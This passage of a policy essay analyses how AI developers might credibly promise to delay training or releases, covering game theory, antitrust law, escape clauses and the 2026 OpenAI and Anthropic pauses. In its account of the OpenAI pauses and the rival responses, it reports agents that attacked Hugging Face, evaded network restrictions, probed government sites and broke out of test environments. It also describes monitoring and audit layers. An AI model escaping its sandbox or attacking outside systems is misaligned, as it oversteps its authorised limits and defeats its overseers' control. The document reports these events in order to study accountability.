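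A firm can also promise to wait only as long as its rival does. If it can respond to a breach immediately, the rival never gets the 5 from releasing alone, and both firms drop to 2. If responding takes a fraction f of the period, the rival earns 5f + 2(1 − f), which is less than 3 only when f is below one-third. In a six-month contest, the firm would have to respond within two months. A developer with a finished model can release it in a day, but one that has postponed a training run would have no model to release. Conditional promises therefore work much better for delayed releases than for delayed training.

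American courts enforce an agreed sum for breach of contract only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, and refuse one meant as punishment. In the game, a rival that waits while the other firm releases loses 2, and the other firm gains 2. Compensation would therefore cancel the gain but leave the firm no worse off for breaking its promise. If the breach might go unnoticed, the expected compensation would be less than the gain. A contract between rivals also raises problems under competition law.

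Amodei relies more on reward than on punishment, an approach he calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. In the game, a reward above 2 for keeping a promise works as well as a penalty above 2 for breaking it.

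The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to set an example, which encourages others to race as well. He also suspects that some job candidates cite a safety practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead other employers to overestimate the practice's value. Amodei concedes that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Visible practices such as publishing safety research probably do help a company recruit, but recruiting is a weaker reason to keep a promise that nobody outside the company can see.

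### Competition law and agreements to delay

The most direct solution would be for rivals to agree to wait, but American competition law makes that risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to limit output. A society of engineers once barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that defence, holding that competitors can't justify such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is unsafe.

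Agreements between competitors to hold back a product deserve suspicion, because firms allowed to hold back a dangerous product together can use the same meetings to hold back an expensive improvement. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American car makers of having conspired since 1953 to avoid competing over pollution controls, and the companies settled the case that year.

Constantin reports that Amodei has asked Washington to mediate safety talks between competitors or to give them narrow permission. The Justice Department can already tell firms whether it would challenge a proposed arrangement by issuing a business review letter, a form of comfort letter. As with other comfort letters, states and private parties can still sue, and private parties can recover three times their losses. Only Congress could give developers a complete antitrust exemption.

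Developers do not need an antitrust exemption to lobby together, because the courts have protected joint petitions to government by rivals since a 1961 case between railroads and truckers. Several developers could therefore jointly ask an agency to clarify a rule, and each could then decide alone whether to wait for the answer.

A public offer to hold back if others do is harder to classify under antitrust law. The Federal Trade Commission has acted against firms that invited competitors to collude even when nobody accepted, including a publisher of newspaper coupons whose chief executive had signalled a pricing plan on a call with analysts. The legal risk is probably smaller for an offer about safety, particularly when the government encourages the talks, but a cautious lawyer would still want that encouragement in writing.

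### Escape clauses

Some companies' safety frameworks contain an escape clause, which lets the company weaken its safeguards if a rival moves first without similar ones.

OpenAI's 2023 framework made no exception for competitors' releases, but the company added one in April 2025. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reported that the company "may adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under its own conditions, OpenAI must tell the public, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

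Anthropic also loosened its commitment to hold back. The first version of its safety policy, in 2023, allowed for looser rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it threatened an imminent catastrophe. The 2024 version added that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if any other frontier developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Time magazine reported that the company had dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind.

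The argument for these escape clauses is that one company's restraint protects few people if a comparable model is already available without safeguards. In the two-firm game, an escape clause also works as a conditional promise, because it lets a firm threaten to take away the advantage its rival would get from moving first. But the company that wants to release also decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable. If two firms have such a clause, one mistaken judgement could free both from their promises.

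The older promises to stop regardless of rivals were worded more strictly, but the game gives little reason to think a company would have kept them once doing so became a large disadvantage. The newer wording is probably a more accurate forecast of what companies will do. An accurate forecast of limited restraint is more useful to a rival deciding whether to wait than a strict promise the rival doesn't believe.

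Laws can also affect how much companies promise. After SB 53 made safety frameworks binding in California, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for Californian and EU requirements and kept the practices that go beyond the law in its older document. This division is sensible for a company facing two legal systems, but it also fits the worry that firms will make fewer written promises once courts can enforce them.

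### How companies kept earlier promises

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies on matters such as security testing before release. Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on their public conduct. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83 percent.

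The lowest scores were for protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies got zero. A company with a zero may have neglected its security, or it may have kept its measures private, which it has good reason to do. Rivals can't tell which, and a promise helps them only if they can tell whether it is being kept.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. In 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, counted 12 companies with such a framework. Twenty had signed the promise by then. Because the promise had a date and required a public document, anyone could see which companies had missed the deadline.

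The Seoul signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. Keeping this promise could cost a company a great deal, but outsiders have almost no way to check it because each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own models against them. The part of the pledge that outsiders could check was easy to keep.

### OpenAI's pauses

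OpenAI announced a two-week training pause on 18 August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Altman said its unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Anthropic did not match the pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued its own safety guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require one, and concludes that neither company was stopping. Anthropic may have been right about its guardrails, but any firm that wants to keep training has a reason to make that argument.

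*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that by 11 September Altman was discussing whether OpenAI could coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. OpenAI paused frontier model training again before any such agreement existed. On 20 September an agent in one of its training environments got round the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the internet. The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later.

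On 25 September, OpenAI announced a pause in training and evaluation of its newest models and in any internal use of them that involved tools. ChatGPT and the company's service for developers kept running. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes the company's condition for resuming, "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

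OpenAI later dated the pause from 20 September to 1 October. If that is right, it lasted 11 days and the public didn't know about it for the first five. Condon, writing at the time, placed the decision on the day of the announcement. Outsiders couldn't determine when the pause began. They also couldn't judge whether OpenAI had met its condition for ending it, because the condition was the company's own confidence.

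Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in November that the pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". This is plausible, since rivals could keep training. But Siddiqui reported that earlier in September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Pausing would have hurt OpenAI less if it could give some of the idle capacity to customers, though nobody outside the company knows whether it did.

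The postponement of GPT-6.1 Astra was easier to see. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI announced on 28 September that it was holding the model back, and that its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI wanted to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. Customers could tell that the model wasn't available, but not how far it had fallen short or whether OpenAI would have released it that week if the bar had been lower.

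Rivals responded to their own incidents more than to OpenAI's pause. According to 北京商报, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and halted non-essential training after its own models had broken out of test environments. The US government did not press anyone to join the pause. Trump told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes", although he had just agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on the dangers of AI.

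### Anthropic's delay and its request for a law

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Anthropic wanted time to protect the next model's weights and improve its alignment, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no incident had caused the delay.

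The company had also stopped general release of new frontier models until the classifiers that block misuse improved, and some launches had been delayed. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving later ones. Amodei called this an experiment that might get longer.

Amodei called six weeks very substantial, given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the news, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One morning's price is weak evidence that the delay did little harm, and investors may have been reacting to the prospect of a law that would slow competitors too. But a delay that does a company little harm is a poor guide to whether it would accept a longer one.

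Outsiders can check part of such a promise, since they can see whether a new model goes on general sale. Because Anthropic's shares are publicly traded, investors could also sue over a knowingly false statement about its training schedule. That discourages lying about a delay, but the company could still change its mind. Only someone inside, such as an embedded evaluator, could check compliance with the 14-day rule.

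Google DeepMind gave no sign of slowing down. The day before Amodei's announcement, it credited a leap in its Gemini models to AI improving itself, the process that Anthropic's waiting period is meant to slow.

Amodei asked Congress for a federal law that would bind every developer. It would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. He considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that the legal speed limit would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days. That is four to six times as long as Anthropic's own wait.

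A sceptic could call the difference hypocrisy, but it may also be rational. The two-firm game shows why a firm willing to wait 60 days if its rivals had to do the same might wait only 14 on its own. Both explanations predict the same conduct until a law passes, when the test would be whether Anthropic supported strict enforcement against itself.

A law has an advantage over promises because it also covers companies that never made one. Its penalties would still have to be large enough to deter violations, and a federal statute would do little about developers in China. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and he argues that a company that complies with the law should still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness. Under those terms, even a clear statute would leave some legal uncertainty.

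As Parekh notes, Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, which may improve a bill's chances. Trump would still have to sign it, or Congress would need two-thirds majorities to override a veto.

### An agreed limit on capability

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that laboratories agree on limits and use perplexity as a common measure, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments.

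According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI tests its models on private computer code that it keeps out of their training. The loss on this test, which is the logarithm of perplexity, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. Models began solving open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. Under the proposal, no laboratory would cross a first limit until its monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

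Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on 30 November Altman and Brockman asked for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with adequate safeguards before each further step. Neither their essay nor Pachocki's included an outside check.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's figures and two objections. Each laboratory measures perplexity on its own code, so a loss of 0.76 at one company can't be compared with 0.76 at another. A limit on pretraining would also lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage that trains a model by rewarding good results. Kaplan warned that this shift might be more dangerous.

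Kaplan illustrated the second objection with two OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, near 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal capability index and o1 scores 142.5, because o1 had much more training after the first stage. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still build a much stronger model.

The first objection looks easier to fix. An outside body could score every company's model on a secret test set, although the companies would have to trust that body with early access. The second objection is more serious for anyone relying on the promise, because a company could defeat its purpose without breaking it. A better measure would have to test what the finished model can do. But if those scores were published, rivals would learn exactly how close the race is, which Armstrong and colleagues thought dangerous. An evaluator could avoid much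 of that problem by announcing only whether a model had crossed the limit.

In his post, Kaplan also supported embedding evaluators in laboratories. A limit checked by outside evaluators would be easier to believe than either company's proposal of a pause or a score alone, but no company had agreed to such a limit by early December.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI). The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it created no new legal requirements.

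The companies agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks that the monitoring works, an independent auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees all of it. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes wording that requires companies to fix any problems the internal team finds. None of the four layers commits a company to delay a release or stop a training run while it fixes them.

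Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That fairly describes the incentives, but the Accord could still make later promises easier to believe, because an auditor that already knows a company's systems could check with little extra work whether the company had really paused.

The Accord set no deadlines at first. In early December the companies agreed to form the internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have the board committee meet by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

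The public will be able to see whether each company has named an auditor, but it may not see the findings, because under the four layers the auditors report to a board committee. A company that hires its own auditor and receives the report privately gives its rivals little reason to trust the result. Financial audits have the same conflict of interest, since companies pay their own auditors, but securities law requires listed companies to publish the auditor's opinion and lets regulators punish auditors who get it badly wrong. The Accord has no equivalent of either rule.

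| Promise in 2026 | What outsiders could see | What they could not see |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September training pause | The announcement, five days after the incident | When it began, what stopped, and whether the new safeguards justified the restart |
| OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra | That the model was not on sale | How far it fell short |
| Anthropic's delay to pretraining | Amodei's statement, which investors could sue over if it was knowingly false | Whether training has begun |
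| Anthropic's hold on general release | Whether new frontier models go on sale | How good the classifiers must be |
| Anthropic's 14-day rule | Only what embedded evaluators publish | Day-to-day use of the model |
| White House Accord | Whether companies hire auditors on time | The audit results, unless companies publish them |

### Promises to wait for the law

These companies held back mainly because of safety, so their conduct is indirect evidence about restraint under unclear law, and it probably overstates how much to expect. OpenAI paused after its own agents had escaped, and a repeat would have hurt OpenAI as well as everyone else. But legal doubt doesn't threaten all developers equally. A firm whose lawyers read the rule permissively sees no danger in going ahead, and it gains customers from every rival that waits.

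In other ways a promise to wait for the law is easier to verify. A release is public, so rivals would notice a breach the same day. The agency's answer, which ends the promise, is often public too. A developer could announce that it will not release a model until the agency publishes guidance, or until 1 June if no guidance has appeared. Anyone could check both conditions from outside the company, which they could not do for any of the training pauses. A private clearance, like the one OpenAI received in July, would remove this advantage.

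The risk of a fine under the unclear law also helps deter a firm from breaking its promise. Suppose, in the two-firm game, that a release brings a fine of 4 if the law turns out to forbid it, and that the chance of this is 30 percent. The expected fine is 1.2, so any other penalty for breaking the promise needs to exceed only 0.8 instead of 2. If a court would cancel the fine for lack of fair notice, the other penalty must again exceed 2.

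How confident a developer must be that its rivals will wait depends on how close its own choice is between waiting and releasing. If the chance of a ban in the first section's example rises from 30 to 32 percent, the developer does better by 4 million if it waits when its rivals are certain to wait, and by 9.6 million if it releases when they are certain to release. It should therefore wait only if it is at least 71 percent sure that they will. A rival's public commitment tied to a date and an agency's decision might justify that much confidence, but a promise only to act responsibly should not.
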